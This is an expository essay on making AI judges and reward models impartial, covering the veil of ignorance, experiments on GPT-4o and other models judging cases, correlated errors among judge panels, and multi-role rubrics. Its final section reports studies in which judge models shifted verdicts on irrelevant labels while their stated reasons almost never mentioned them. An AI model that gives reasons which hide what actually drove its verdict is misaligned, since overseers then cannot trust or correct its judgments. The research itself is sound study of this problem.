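The eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Smith thought people judge their own conduct best by consulting an *impartial spectator*, an imagined onlooker with no stake in the matter. Tomczak (2023) explains in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator* that consulting the spectator should correct errors that come from self-interest and from not knowing what other people feel. The spectator therefore has to share something of what Tom would feel on reading the message. It also judges each case on its details instead of applying fixed rules.

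The philosopher John Rawls asked people to choose principles for a society from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own position in it. According to *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, many people regard the resulting choice as fair because nobody can tailor it to their own advantage. Harsanyi's observer, who has an equal chance of being each person, picks whatever gives the highest average utility. Rawls argued that people behind the veil would instead allow inequalities only when these benefit the worst off.

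Maximising the average score and protecting the worse-off person can favour different responses. Suppose Anna would give the warm message a 9 and Tom would give it a 3, while Anna would give the advice to wait a 4 and Tom would give it a 7. The message has the higher average, 6 to 5.5, but its lowest score is 3, compared with 4 for the advice, so a rule that protects the worse-off person favours the advice. Telling a judge that it could be anyone therefore doesn't settle the verdict unless the prompt also includes a rule for handling that uncertainty.

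| Meaning of "impartial" | How a prompt might put it |
|---|---|
| Ignores irrelevant features | "Do not let the order or length of the answers affect your choice." |
| Takes no side | "Judge as a bystander who knows neither person but understands how each of them feels." |
| Could be anyone, highest average | "You have an equal chance of being Anna or Tom. Which answer would you want?" |
| Could be anyone, protects the worse off | "You may be Anna or Tom. Choose the answer that is better for whichever of them does worse." |

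The last prompt really states a criterion, and a judge could apply it without imagining itself in anyone's place.

Rawls meant his veil for choosing general principles, and a developer could use it that way too. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* describes a proposal to select the principles that govern AI from behind a veil, partly because the public can assess a principle more easily than a large dataset of individual choices. If people chose the principles, the judge would receive only the resulting criteria and would not have to adopt a standpoint.

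### What the veil changes in people

*Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports experiments in which some participants thought a problem through from behind a veil of ignorance before making an ordinary decision about it. They made more utilitarian choices than other participants. The effect appeared in a classic moral dilemma, a medical dilemma, a policy question about self-driving cars, and a real choice between giving to a more or a less effective charity.

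The researchers ruled out several other explanations, including reasoning about probabilities and ordinary perspective-taking. Telling people "you could be any of them" therefore has an effect that "consider their point of view" doesn't, and one instruction may not be a substitute for the other in a judge prompt.

A later experiment took place during the Covid-19 pandemic, when American hospitals faced possible shortages of ventilators. A rule that puts younger patients first should save more years of life, but it disadvantages older people, who may prefer a rule that ignores age. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues found in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* that people who reasoned from behind the veil were less inclined to favour the rule that suited them.

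The veil can work even when it adds no new facts. In *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2024), participants could take a gain for themselves at a cost to a stranger. Everyone had an equal chance of being the one who chose. In half the decisions, the instructions mentioned this and asked for a choice before the roles were known. In the other half, they told the participant only that the choice was theirs. Participants took the selfish option significantly less often when the instructions mentioned that the roles could have been reversed.

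Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe explain this with a model of what each person cares about. Let G be the chooser's gain and L the stranger's loss. Someone who thinks only of being the chooser takes the gain if

$$G \ge \beta\,(G+L)$$

where β measures how much they dislike being further ahead of the other person. Someone who keeps both roles in mind takes it only if

$$G - \kappa L \ge \beta\,(G+L)$$

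Here κ, between 0 and 1, is the weight they put on what would happen to them if the other person made the same choice. If β is 0 and κ is 1, the rule reduces to G ≥ L, which is how Harsanyi's observer would choose.

With the scores from the original birthday example, Anna gains 4 points if she chooses the message over the advice (8 instead of 4), and Tom loses 5 (2 instead of 7). If β is 0, Anna chooses the advice only when κ is above 0.8. A veil that made her count each point Tom loses half as much as a point she gains (κ = 0.5) would change her reasoning, but she would still choose the message.

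Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe cite surveys of experiments that compare the choices people make before and after they learn their roles. Several of these experiments found significant differences, while others found mixed results or no significant difference. Where choices differed, people tended to be more generous before they learned their roles.

Removing a person's stake doesn't settle what they will decide, either. Economists study this by asking uninvolved people to redistribute earnings between two workers who competed for a prize. In the model in *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution* (2022), the spectator can't see who performed better. Suppose a spectator thinks the worse performer deserves a share f of the money, and puts the probability that the better performer won at π. The share that comes closest on average to what this spectator considers fair is

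$$r = \pi f + (1-\pi)(1-f)$$

for the loser. A spectator with f = 0.2 who is 90% sure that the better performer won gives the loser 26%. Another with the same idea of fairness who is only 60% sure gives 44%. A spectator who is 90% sure but thinks the worse performer deserves 40% gives 42%. None of them has anything to gain. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025), which studies business students, likewise treats each spectator's choice as the product of a personal fairness ideal. An instruction to be impartial would leave a judge's beliefs and its idea of fairness to its defaults.

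### GPT-4o as an appeals judge

A legal experiment is an unusually good test of whether a model ignores an irrelevant feature. In an earlier study, 31 American federal judges decided a simulated appeal against a war-crimes conviction. The experimenters varied whether a precedent supported affirming or reversing the conviction. They also varied whether the defendant was sympathetic (he regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation) or unsympathetic (he showed no remorse and ridiculed the court). In the experimenters' view, the defendant's later conduct had no legal bearing on the appeal.

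In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o each of the four versions of the case 25 times. They first told it only that it was an appeals judge and had to affirm or reverse. In a separate test, they asked it to predict how 25 judges would vote. The table shows the share of decisions or predicted votes that affirmed the conviction. Some of the figures are calculated from differences that the paper reports.

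| Precedent supports | Defendant | Human judges | GPT-4o deciding | GPT-4o predicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirming | Sympathetic | 40% | 100% | 72% |
| Affirming | Unsympathetic | 100% | 96% | 72% |
| Reversing | Sympathetic | 83% | 80% | 72% |
| Reversing | Unsympathetic | 88% | 72% | 68% |

Each figure for the human judges comes from only six to ten people. Even so, sympathy had a statistically significant effect on their decisions and precedent didn't. GPT-4o followed precedent, and sympathy made no significant difference to its decisions. Law students in the same experiment behaved much as GPT-4o did. So without any instruction to be impartial, GPT-4o was more impartial than the professional judges, in the sense of ignoring what is irrelevant.

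GPT-4o's predictions show a different weakness. Across all four versions, the human judges affirmed 74% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted 71%. But its predictions were almost the same for every version, although the human rate ranged from 40% to 100%. A reward model needs to predict such differences.

Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the human judges. In one prompt, they told it that real judges often consider how sympathetic a defendant is, and that it should do the same. Its decisions still did not differ significantly between the two defendants. GPT-4o often mentioned the sympathetic defendant's work for reconciliation, but only to say that it couldn't outweigh his crimes. The prompt didn't ask GPT-4o to give precedent less weight, but the effect of precedent disappeared because GPT-4o affirmed more often overall.

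Asking GPT-4o to adopt a judicial philosophy changed the wording of its decisions but not the outcome. GPT-4o first read a famous legal fable with five fictional judges and predicted that two of them would affirm in the appeal, two would reverse and one would abstain. When Posner and Saran then told it to adopt each judge's philosophy, it affirmed every time. Asked to be a legal realist, who thinks judges should look beyond the formal rules, it gave moral and practical reasons for the result the rules already required.

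GPT-4o clearly gave new reasons for the same verdict, but this is a weak test of whether the philosophies had any effect. Posner and Saran used only the version in which GPT-4o had affirmed all 25 times. If its log-odds of affirming were 4, a philosophy that subtracted 2 would still leave it affirming 88% of the time. The versions in which precedent supported reversal would have left more room for a change. A realist could also sincerely favour affirming, so the unchanged verdict may not be a mistake.

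Two other prompts gave GPT-4o a role other than judge. As a participant in a social science experiment, it again followed precedent and ignored sympathy. As a legal scholar asked whether the trial court had been right, it followed precedent more closely than before but also responded to sympathy. Posner and Saran say this brought it closer to the human judges. But as they describe the result, GPT-4o agreed more often with the conviction of the *sympathetic* defendant, whereas the human judges were harder on the unsympathetic one.

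Ordinary variation may explain some of these differences. When Posner and Saran repeated the main experiment with the same random seeds, 24 of the 100 decisions changed, although the overall pattern held. They also ran 14 replications with other models and settings. Sympathy helped the defendant in three, hurt him in one and had no significant effect in the other ten. GPT-4.1 followed precedent at one randomness setting but tended to decide against it at another.

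The researchers suggest that newer models responded to sympathy because they could read the whole file, while GPT-4o worked from summaries that may have lost the subtle cues. This seems unlikely to be the main reason. They report that the cues were in the statement of facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full, and that GPT-4o mentioned them in its written reasons.

Posner and Saran doubt that GPT-4o was the better judge, since by the same standard law students would be better judges than professionals. They think GPT-4o may have absorbed the official story that judges simply apply rules. Whether ignoring sympathy is a virtue depends on what one thinks judges are for. They also note that a judge could arguably treat remorse as evidence of the defendant's state of mind at the time. An instruction to ignore irrelevant features doesn't settle which features are irrelevant.

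### Models behind a veil and models with a stake

In an experiment on Rawls's idea, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had groups of five students agree on a principle for distributing income before they knew which income class they would be in. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with groups of AI agents. The groups could choose the highest possible minimum income, the highest average income, the highest average with a guaranteed minimum (a *floor*), or the highest average with a limit on inequality. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues also varied the models and the language of the agents' descriptions.

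| Groups | Average with a floor | Highest minimum | Either of the others | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (34) | 23 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Models, main experiment (33) | 29 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Chinese models (33) | 15 | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| American models (33) | 21 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Descriptions in English (34) | 30 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Descriptions in Mandarin (34) | 27 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Descriptions in Spanish (34) | 17 | 0 | 2 | 15 |

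People and models mostly chose the same compromise. Only one human group chose the option with the highest minimum, which is closest to Rawls, and only one chose the option with the highest average, which is closest to Harsanyi. The models agreed with each other more than people did.

The experiment can't show how the veil affected the models, because every group deliberated behind it. They might have chosen the same principle without it, since that principle is moderate and easy to defend. The variation between models and languages is more informative. The veil is supposed to remove whatever is particular to the chooser, yet Chinese models chose the highest minimum in 14 of 33 groups and American models in 4. With Spanish descriptions, nearly half the groups failed to agree.

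A model's position can affect its judgment even when it is asked to be fair. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B to divide goods fairly, sometimes as an outside planner and sometimes as one of the recipients. People who had answered similar questions showed no significant difference between the two positions, but all four models' answers differed significantly. As recipients, the models sometimes favoured themselves and sometimes gave up goods to benefit others.

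These models could interpret "fair" in several ways. In one of the paper's examples, two people value three goods differently. The most equal division gives each person goods worth 35 to them. The division that is best for the worse-off person gives them 45 and 65, and the one with the highest total gives them 80 and 40. When the models produced a division themselves, they rarely chose the most equal one unless it had some other advantage, but GPT-4o and Claude consistently preferred equality when picking the fairest division from a list. A pairwise judge also picks from a list, so it may apply a different standard of fairness than the same model does when it writes an answer.

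More recent models also change their behaviour when a prompt gives them something to lose. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) told each model that it was one of four pirates dividing a treasure, and how much each item was worth to it. The model then had to say whether it accepted its share or wanted to swap with another pirate. The researchers matched every question to one that a real participant had answered, with 150 participants in all.

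The models agreed with the matching participant only 55% to 67% of the time, and the most recent, GPT-5.6-Terra, agreed 61% of the time. They readily accepted swaps that made someone better off and nobody worse off, but they almost never accepted a swap that helped another pirate and left them worse off, which people sometimes did. A few sentences in the prompt were enough to make the models choose more selfishly than people in the same position, even though the models had nothing to gain.

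A model can also become more impartial without being instructed to. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, had six models judge moral dilemmas alone and then after discussion with copies of themselves. Discussion made all six more willing to accept direct harm to one person for the benefit of several. The paper separates two possible reasons for this, equal concern for everyone and a weaker commitment to moral rules. Some models showed greater impartiality after discussion, while others mainly became more willing to break rules. A veil prompt that produced more utilitarian verdicts would need the same check, because a judge can become more accepting of harm to one person without becoming fairer to that person.

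### Whether a model can stand nowhere in particular

These results bear on a philosophical argument that language models might be better suited to impartial judgment than people. Rawls's veil of ignorance requires people to set aside their class, sex and upbringing, which nobody can fully do. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, points out that a language model has no inherited wealth, family or childhood to set aside, and pays nothing if taxes rise. It has also learned from the writing of people in many different positions. Rawls sought impartiality by removing identities, but a model might approach it by combining them, which Neuman calls a "view from everywhere".

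Neuman presents this as a hypothesis and gives four explanations for why a model might sound impartial. It might reason as Rawls's choosers do. It might average the opinions in its training data, or repeat the views of the educated, English-speaking institutions that produced much of that data. Or later training might have rewarded it for talking about fairness and inclusion. All four could lead to the same recommendation in much the same words, so the written reasons don't show which explanation is correct.

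Neuman proposes comparing a model's choices with no assigned identity, with various assigned identities, and behind a veil of ignorance. One version of the veil would give the model an equal chance of being each person, which distinguishes Harsanyi's reasoning from Rawls's. Another test would use invented groups, such as "Orins" and "Belans", so that the model couldn't rely on familiar opinions about real ones. If replacing only the invented names with familiar ones changed the model's choice, the names would have caused the change. The paper reports no results from these tests.

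A developer could run a small version of this test on Anna's request. The judge would score both answers as Anna, as Tom, and then with an equal chance of being either. Suppose it scored the message 8 as Anna and 2 as Tom, and the advice 4 as Anna and 7 as Tom. It should then prefer the advice behind the veil. If it still preferred the message, it would have failed to weigh the interests it had just described. Passing would show only that the judge was consistent, since its idea of Tom could still be wrong.

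The main reply to Neuman is that having no social position doesn't make a model neutral. The judges that Occhipinti and colleagues tested without a profile were closer to some groups of annotators than to others, and Neuman accepts that a model's unprompted views are not demographically neutral. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave models from most of the major developers a moral psychology questionnaire about which concerns matter to them. Their answers differed from one another's and from those of a representative sample of people, and the differences were larger for more capable models. One would expect more capable models to become more alike if they were better at combining everyone's views. The differences between Chinese and American models behind Deck and colleagues' veil also suggest that a model without a social position isn't neutral.

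An older objection to any impartial spectator, human or artificial, is that people build it from the attitudes around them, so it tends to share their society's biases. Tomczak thinks that a model trained on a wider range of circumstances than any one person encounters could partly correct these biases. But a model trained only on the circumstances of the society that uses it could strengthen them, because people would take its advice as confirmation of what they already believed. Neuman cites a related criticism by the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, that the ideal of impartiality lets a dominant group present its standpoint as universal.

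For a reward model, the risk is greatest when the same network writes the answers and judges them, as in DeepSeek-V4. According to Tomczak, Smith's remedy was to seek the views of people far outside one's own community. A reward model can't get those views by imagining such people, so the developer has to ask them.

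## Whether several standpoints from one model give independent judgments

Consulting people is slow, so designers often prompt one model in several roles instead and pool its judgments. To compare the two answers to Anna's request, the model might judge once as Anna, once as Tom and once as an outside observer. Designers hope that each judgment will reflect something the others leave out and that the errors will cancel out.

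The second hope relies on a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters are right more often than not and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters join. For example, if three independent voters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78.4% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

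### Counting effective votes

Most panels fall between these extremes. Suppose the errors of n voters all have variance σ², and the average correlation between two voters' errors is ρ̄. The variance of the panel's average error is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)\bar\rho\bigr)$$

A panel of m independent voters would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of *effective votes*, a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

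$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

The effective number of independent votes from n judges falls from n to one as the correlation between their errors rises from zero to one. As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ̄, where ρ̄ is the average correlation between pairs of judges, so adding more judges can't raise it above that limit. Researchers measure the correlation by recording a 1 for each item a judge gets wrong and a 0 for each item it gets right, then comparing the judges' records. The effective number describes an average of the votes, so it's only a rough guide to the accuracy of a majority vote.

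### Three personas with the same evidence

In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) tested a panel of three personas, all played by GPT-5.5 Chat, that judged whether a supplied text supported a claim. The sceptic looked for contradictions and gaps, the advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences, and the domain expert checked whether the evidence covered everything in the claim. Each persona gave a verdict, read the others' arguments and could then change its verdict.

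Across six datasets, the error correlation was 0.516 between the sceptic and the advocate, 0.645 between the sceptic and the domain expert, and 0.858 between the advocate and the domain expert. The mean is 0.673, so

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.673} \approx 1.3$$

Adding more personas with the same overlap would never raise the total above 1/0.673, or about 1.5 effective votes. The table shows the overlap for each dataset and the effective votes calculated from the three correlations.

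| Dataset | Sceptic and advocate | Sceptic and expert | Advocate and expert | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE (Wikipedia claims) | 0.288 | 0.405 | 0.927 | 1.44 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.375 | 0.532 | 0.888 | 1.37 |
| VitaminC (small factual edits) | 0.527 | 0.733 | 0.671 | 1.31 |
| RAGTruth (answers from retrieved text) | 0.521 | 0.766 | 0.762 | 1.27 |
| HaluEval (invented answers) | 0.790 | 0.853 | 0.925 | 1.11 |
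| Composed (four claims joined) | 0.983 | 0.867 | 0.867 | 1.07 |

The sceptic's errors differed most from the advocate's on WiCE and SciFact, while the advocate and the domain expert largely duplicated each other on every dataset. On WiCE, the sceptic and the advocate alone would count as 1.55 independent votes, more than all three personas, because adding the expert nearly doubles the weight of the advocate's mistakes. The panel's voting rule made this worse by letting any two personas settle the verdict before the sceptic's veto applied. The advocate and the expert could therefore overrule the sceptic even when it had found something they missed.

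However, a low correlation between errors doesn't prove that the sceptic contributed new information. Suppose the sceptic and the advocate rate the support for every claim identically, but the sceptic accepts only ratings above 0.8 and the advocate accepts anything above 0.4. The sceptic will mostly err by rejecting supported claims and the advocate by accepting unsupported ones, so their errors will barely overlap even though their ratings are identical. In a reward model that compares two answers, this difference in strictness would cancel out because it would shift both answers' scores equally.

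Ji's other results suggest that much of what the panel did was adjust its strictness. Arguments in the second round were usually close to those in the first. When Ji rewrote the personas' prompts with an automated method, the best of seven new versions raised accuracy on 120 held-out items from 53.3% to 59.2%. All of the gain came from seven items on which the original panel had abstained, and it is uncertain because repeated runs of the original prompts varied by about 3.3 points. The panel got 49 of the 120 items wrong under the original prompts and all seven alternatives.

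### Different prompts and different models

Panels of different models also share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with an expected number below one if their errors had been independent.

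The panel was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as its best member at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On 1,000 comparisons between two answers, which is closer to a reward model's task, the panel was worth 1.99 votes and was right 92.7% of the time, below its best member's 95.5%. A designer wouldn't know in advance which member was best, so a panel could still be the safer choice.

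Rewording the prompt for all nine judges left the number of effective votes almost unchanged. Asking them to reason before answering lowered it to 1.94, perhaps because the reasoning led them to the same mistakes. Kohli did not test personas but notes that they could change the correlations.

In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues at Amazon (2026) compared the effects of changing the prompt and changing the model. They combined seven models with three prompts to make 21 judges, which checked whether product descriptions supported statements such as "the colour is silver". One prompt gave direct instructions, another included examples, and the third assigned a role. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.53 when they used the same model and 0.34 when they used different models. Because their errors were correlated, the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes.

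By the same formula, three prompts for one model give about 1.5 effective votes, and three models with one prompt give about 1.8. A single judge averaged 88.0% accuracy, one model with three prompts 89.9%, and three models with one prompt 91.8%. The full panel reached 95.2%, against 92.1% for the best single judge, so a panel can improve accuracy even with few effective votes. These figures probably overstate the panel's accuracy, because the researchers accepted 89% of the reference labels without human review after the panel's majority agreed with them.

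Roles played by one model may also share that model's preferences. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found preferences linked to the judge's model family in all four families it tested. A panel drawn from several families can partly balance these preferences, but when one model plays every role, the panel includes only one family.

### Agreement without accuracy

Judges that share a mistaken belief can agree almost perfectly. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) tested whether Gemini 3 Flash could predict the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and records which works better. The model saw screenshots of both versions and voted 16 times. The task resembles judging on behalf of users because the correct answer depends on what visitors did.

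Dooskin compared the model's usual prompt with one rewritten to stop it from favouring the original page too often. On 158 tests, the two prompts' verdicts agreed closely with each other (Cohen's kappa 0.878) but much less with the real outcomes (0.212 and 0.183). In the 36 tests where each prompt's 16 votes were unanimous, the two verdicts always matched. Switching to a different Gemini model lowered the agreement between judges to 0.736, still far above either model's agreement with the outcomes.

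Dooskin estimates that 16 votes are worth about two independent ones. This estimate uses the correlation between the judges' votes rather than between their errors, and votes would also be highly correlated if the judges were always right. But these judges were usually not much better than chance, so shared accuracy can explain little of their agreement. Many of the A/B tests had no statistically significant winner, which could make the judges look less accurate than they are, but in a larger set of tests the judge did no better on those that had one. The company behind the study sells this kind of prediction, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

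People can share mistaken beliefs too. Fifteen practitioners who judged 50 of these tests agreed moderately well (kappa 0.53) but predicted the outcomes no better than chance. By Dooskin's measure, they were worth about 1.8 independent votes. Kohli's ten human annotators were worth more, an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 votes, but they were labelling everyday sentences, whereas Dooskin's practitioners had probably learned many of the same rules about web design.

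### Personas on questions with right answers

*SLMJury* tested six personas, including a strict and a lenient one, on questions with right answers, where a judge's persona should have little effect on its accuracy. The personas changed Qwen3-14B's accuracy by only 0.08 points, but Llama-3.1-8B was less stable. When it gave one-word verdicts on students' solutions with a reference answer available, the lenient persona lowered its accuracy from 86.8% to 76.6%.

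The lenient prompt instructed the judge to give partial credit and forgive errors, and the researchers suspect that Llama began to accept any reasonable attempt. In that sense, Llama followed the persona more closely than Qwen did, but this made its marking worse.

Individual verdicts may have changed even though accuracy was stable. A persona that corrected 1,000 mistakes and made 1,000 new ones across its 64,824 judgments would have the same accuracy. With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, all six personas raised the accuracy of quick verdicts, by 0.8 to 2.2 points. Since the strict and lenient personas both helped, some of the effect may come from adding any persona at all.

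These results can't show what happens on questions of value. To calculate effective votes, an experimenter has to know which verdicts are errors. In the birthday case, a judge speaking as Tom or Anna is correct when it gives the verdict that person would give. The experimenter could collect both people's choices over many such cases, count a persona's verdict as an error when it differs from that person's choice, and correlate the two personas' errors. Comparing only the personas' verdicts could mislead, because two stereotyped personas may disagree constantly, while two accurate ones may agree because the people they represent do.

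When interests conflict, pooling judgments also has a different purpose from reducing random mistakes, because Tom's objection to the message isn't a mistake for Anna's vote to cancel. If a designer adds Anna's best friend to the panel, the message may win by two votes to one. The result then depends on whom the designer included, even if the model represents all three people perfectly.

### Roles that write the criteria

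The strongest evidence in favour of using several roles comes from a system in which the roles don't vote. *Many Voices, One Reward* introduces Multi-Role Rubric Generation, which works as follows:

1. The model reads the user's request and writes a sample answer of its own.
2. It reads both in each of five roles: user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist.
3. In each role, it writes a short list of yes-or-no criteria, usually three to seven, and gives each a weight from 1 to 3.
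4. A program combines the lists and removes criteria with identical wording.
5. The model marks every candidate answer against each criterion, using one prompt with no role.

The answer's score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets:

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and s_k is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if not. The model writes the criteria before it sees the candidate answers, the same precaution as in *Unbiased Principles, Robust Rewards*.

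In one example, a user asks for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. A general evaluator's rubric gave credit for listing all the companies, while the rubric from the five roles gave credit for admitting that the request was impractical and setting a narrower scope.

The researchers tested the method on benchmarks where the better answer is known. RewardBench 2 mostly requires the judge to score one correct answer above three wrong ones, and JudgeBench pairs one correct answer with one wrong one. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

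| Who wrote the criteria | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One role (range across the five) | 33.0–37.8% | 36.2–44.8% |
| One general evaluator | 40.3% | 40.9% |
| The general evaluator, run five times | 43.9% | 45.1% |
| Five roles | 51.2% | 55.1% |
| Five roles, with a language model merging their criteria | 46.2% | 47.1% |

The most useful comparison is with the general evaluator run five times, because that gives the model as many attempts to write criteria as the five roles do. The roles still scored 7.3 points higher on RewardBench 2 and 10.0 points higher on JudgeBench. The gain doesn't seem to come from any single role, since on RewardBench 2 each role alone did worse than the general evaluator, and leaving out any one of the five usually made only a moderate difference.

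The method also beat a single general evaluator on four larger models. With gpt-oss-120b, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 74.5% on RewardBench 2 and from 67.8% to 74.8% on JudgeBench. But the comparison with five runs of the general evaluator covers only the 3B model, so it is unclear how much of the larger models' gain comes from the roles rather than from having more criteria.

Ties may explain part of the improvement. Guessing would get 50% on JudgeBench, yet every single role scored below that, probably because ties counted as errors. A short list of yes-or-no criteria often gives two answers the same score, as happened in one of the paper's own examples. Suppose a short rubric ties on 30% of pairs and is right on 64% of the rest, for an accuracy of about 45%. A longer one that ties on only 10% and is right on 61% of the rest would score about 55%. It would seem ten points better while being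 slightly less accurate whenever it picked a winner. (These tie rates are invented.)

Five runs of one evaluator may produce many criteria that differ only in wording, and these do little to break ties. Criteria from different roles cover a wider range, so they would break more ties. Merging similar criteria and removing conflicting ones would bring some ties back, which could help explain why this step lowered accuracy. The researchers suggest instead that merging removes useful differences between the roles. Counting each tie as half right would help distinguish between the two explanations.

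Breaking ties is useful in itself for training, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all have the same score. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 2,000 requests, using GPT-4o to write the rubrics and gpt-oss-120b to score the answers. On BiGGen Bench, a test of general abilities, the score rose from 57.8% to 63.7% with five roles and to 62.0% with one general evaluator. On HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations, it rose from 25.6% to 32.1% with five roles and to 28.7% with one general evaluator.

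Most of the roles' advantage on the medical test was in communication quality (55.1%, against 43.0% for the general evaluator). They scored slightly lower on accuracy (24.3% against 25.8%). Two of the five roles, the educator and the linguist, focus mainly on explanation and language, so the choice of roles may have influenced what the assistant learned. The training experiment had no version with repeated general rubrics, so it can't show that the roles did better than a longer list of criteria would have.

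### Choosing criteria or casting verdicts

Roles seem to contribute more when they choose criteria than when they cast verdicts, but these studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is indirect. A plausible reason for the difference is that a majority vote discards a concern that only one role raises, while a pooled rubric keeps it.

Suppose each of five roles has a 30% chance of thinking of Tom's request not to be contacted, independently of the others. The chance that at least one adds it to the rubric is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, but the chance that at least three think of it, enough for a majority vote, is only 16%. Roles within one model won't be fully independent, so the real difference would probably be smaller, but a single unusual role can still add a criterion the others miss.

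*JudgeProfile* also supports this. Its judges mostly agreed about an answer's separate qualities but weighted them differently, so a role that selects and weights criteria can affect the part of the judgment on which judges differ most. It can't correct a mistake in checking a criterion, because the same model checks them all. If that model wrongly decides that Anna's message respects Tom's request, using five sets of criteria won't fix the error.

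The experiments also don't show that the roles represented anyone faithfully. The researchers didn't ask real users or educators whether the criteria matched their concerns, and the benchmarks test whether the model picks the generally better answer. The "user" in the prompt is an impatient professional who spends over eight hours a day with AI assistants, and seems unlike Anna. None of the five roles is someone the answer affects, so Tom's interests would enter the rubric only if the criteria from another role happened to include them.

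A designer could add Tom as a sixth role, but his criteria might still have little effect on the score. In the earlier rubric of four equal criteria, a response that ignored his request lost a quarter of the score. In a rubric of 25 criteria with an average weight of 2, it would lose only 6%, even if that criterion had the maximum weight of 3.

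## Stated reasons and internal representations

A critique written from Tom's standpoint can discuss his wishes even if they had no effect on the score. The critique shows what determined the verdict only if the judge's stated reasons are the ones that actually produced it.

### Reasons that produce a verdict and reasons that fit one

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. A judge's critique can therefore affect its score only if the critique comes first, though a later critique may seem to explain the score well. Even a critique that comes first may only support a preference the model already had when it began to write.

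A developer can test whether a judge's stated reason affects its verdict by changing only the reason. Suppose the judge writes that the message ignores Tom's request, then picks the advice to wait. The developer could replace that sentence with a remark about punctuation and let the judge finish. If the judge now picks the message, the sentence about Tom helped produce the original verdict. If it still picks the advice, the sentence was probably not needed.

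Written reasoning helps some judges, since the share of pairs that RewardAnything ordered correctly was eight points lower without it. *SLMJury* suggests that reasoning may also give a persona more influence over a weak judge, because each extra token is another place where the persona can steer the judge.

In other cases, the order of rationale and verdict makes little difference. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) reran a judge, Qwen3.5-397B, with a prompt that asked for evidence and a rationale before the verdict. The judge gave the same verdict on 275 of 299 conversations (92%). The changes went in no consistent direction, so some may be ordinary variation between runs.

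### Labels that change verdicts without appearing in the reasons

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges report what influences them. They gave six models 100 pairs of answers to factual questions, from the ELI5 dataset, and 100 pairs of short stories, from LitBench. After each pair, they added an invented label for each text, such as "Response 2 was written recently (in 2025)". Other labels gave the text's source or the author's education, age, gender or ethnicity. The models judged every pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time.

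The researchers measured how far the swap shifted the judge's choices. If a judge picks the first story 60% of the time when that story has the "new" label, and 44% when the other story has it, the shift is 16 percentage points. They also counted how many of the judge's written reasons mentioned the label. The table gives the results for stories.

| Judge | New over old: shift | Reasons mentioning it | Human over AI: shift | Reasons mentioning it | Educated over uneducated: shift | Reasons mentioning it |
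|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 9 | 1% | 7 | 0% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31 | 0% | 45 | 1.5% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 25 | 0% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 25 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama3-70B | 14 | 0% | 11 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

A shift of 71 points means that on at least 71% of the pairs, Claude 3 Haiku chose whichever story had the newer date. An accurate account of its choices would have mentioned the date at least that often, but its stated reasons never did.

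Across all the labels, the judges' reasons mentioned the label 10% of the time for the factual answers in ELI5 and 2% of the time on LitBench, although the average shift was smaller on ELI5 (18 points against 23). On ELI5, Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57% of its reasons, with a shift of 32 points, and Gemma mentioned it in 46%, with a shift of 37. These two judges may have reported the date's influence fairly well, but the totals don't show whether they mentioned it in the cases it decided.

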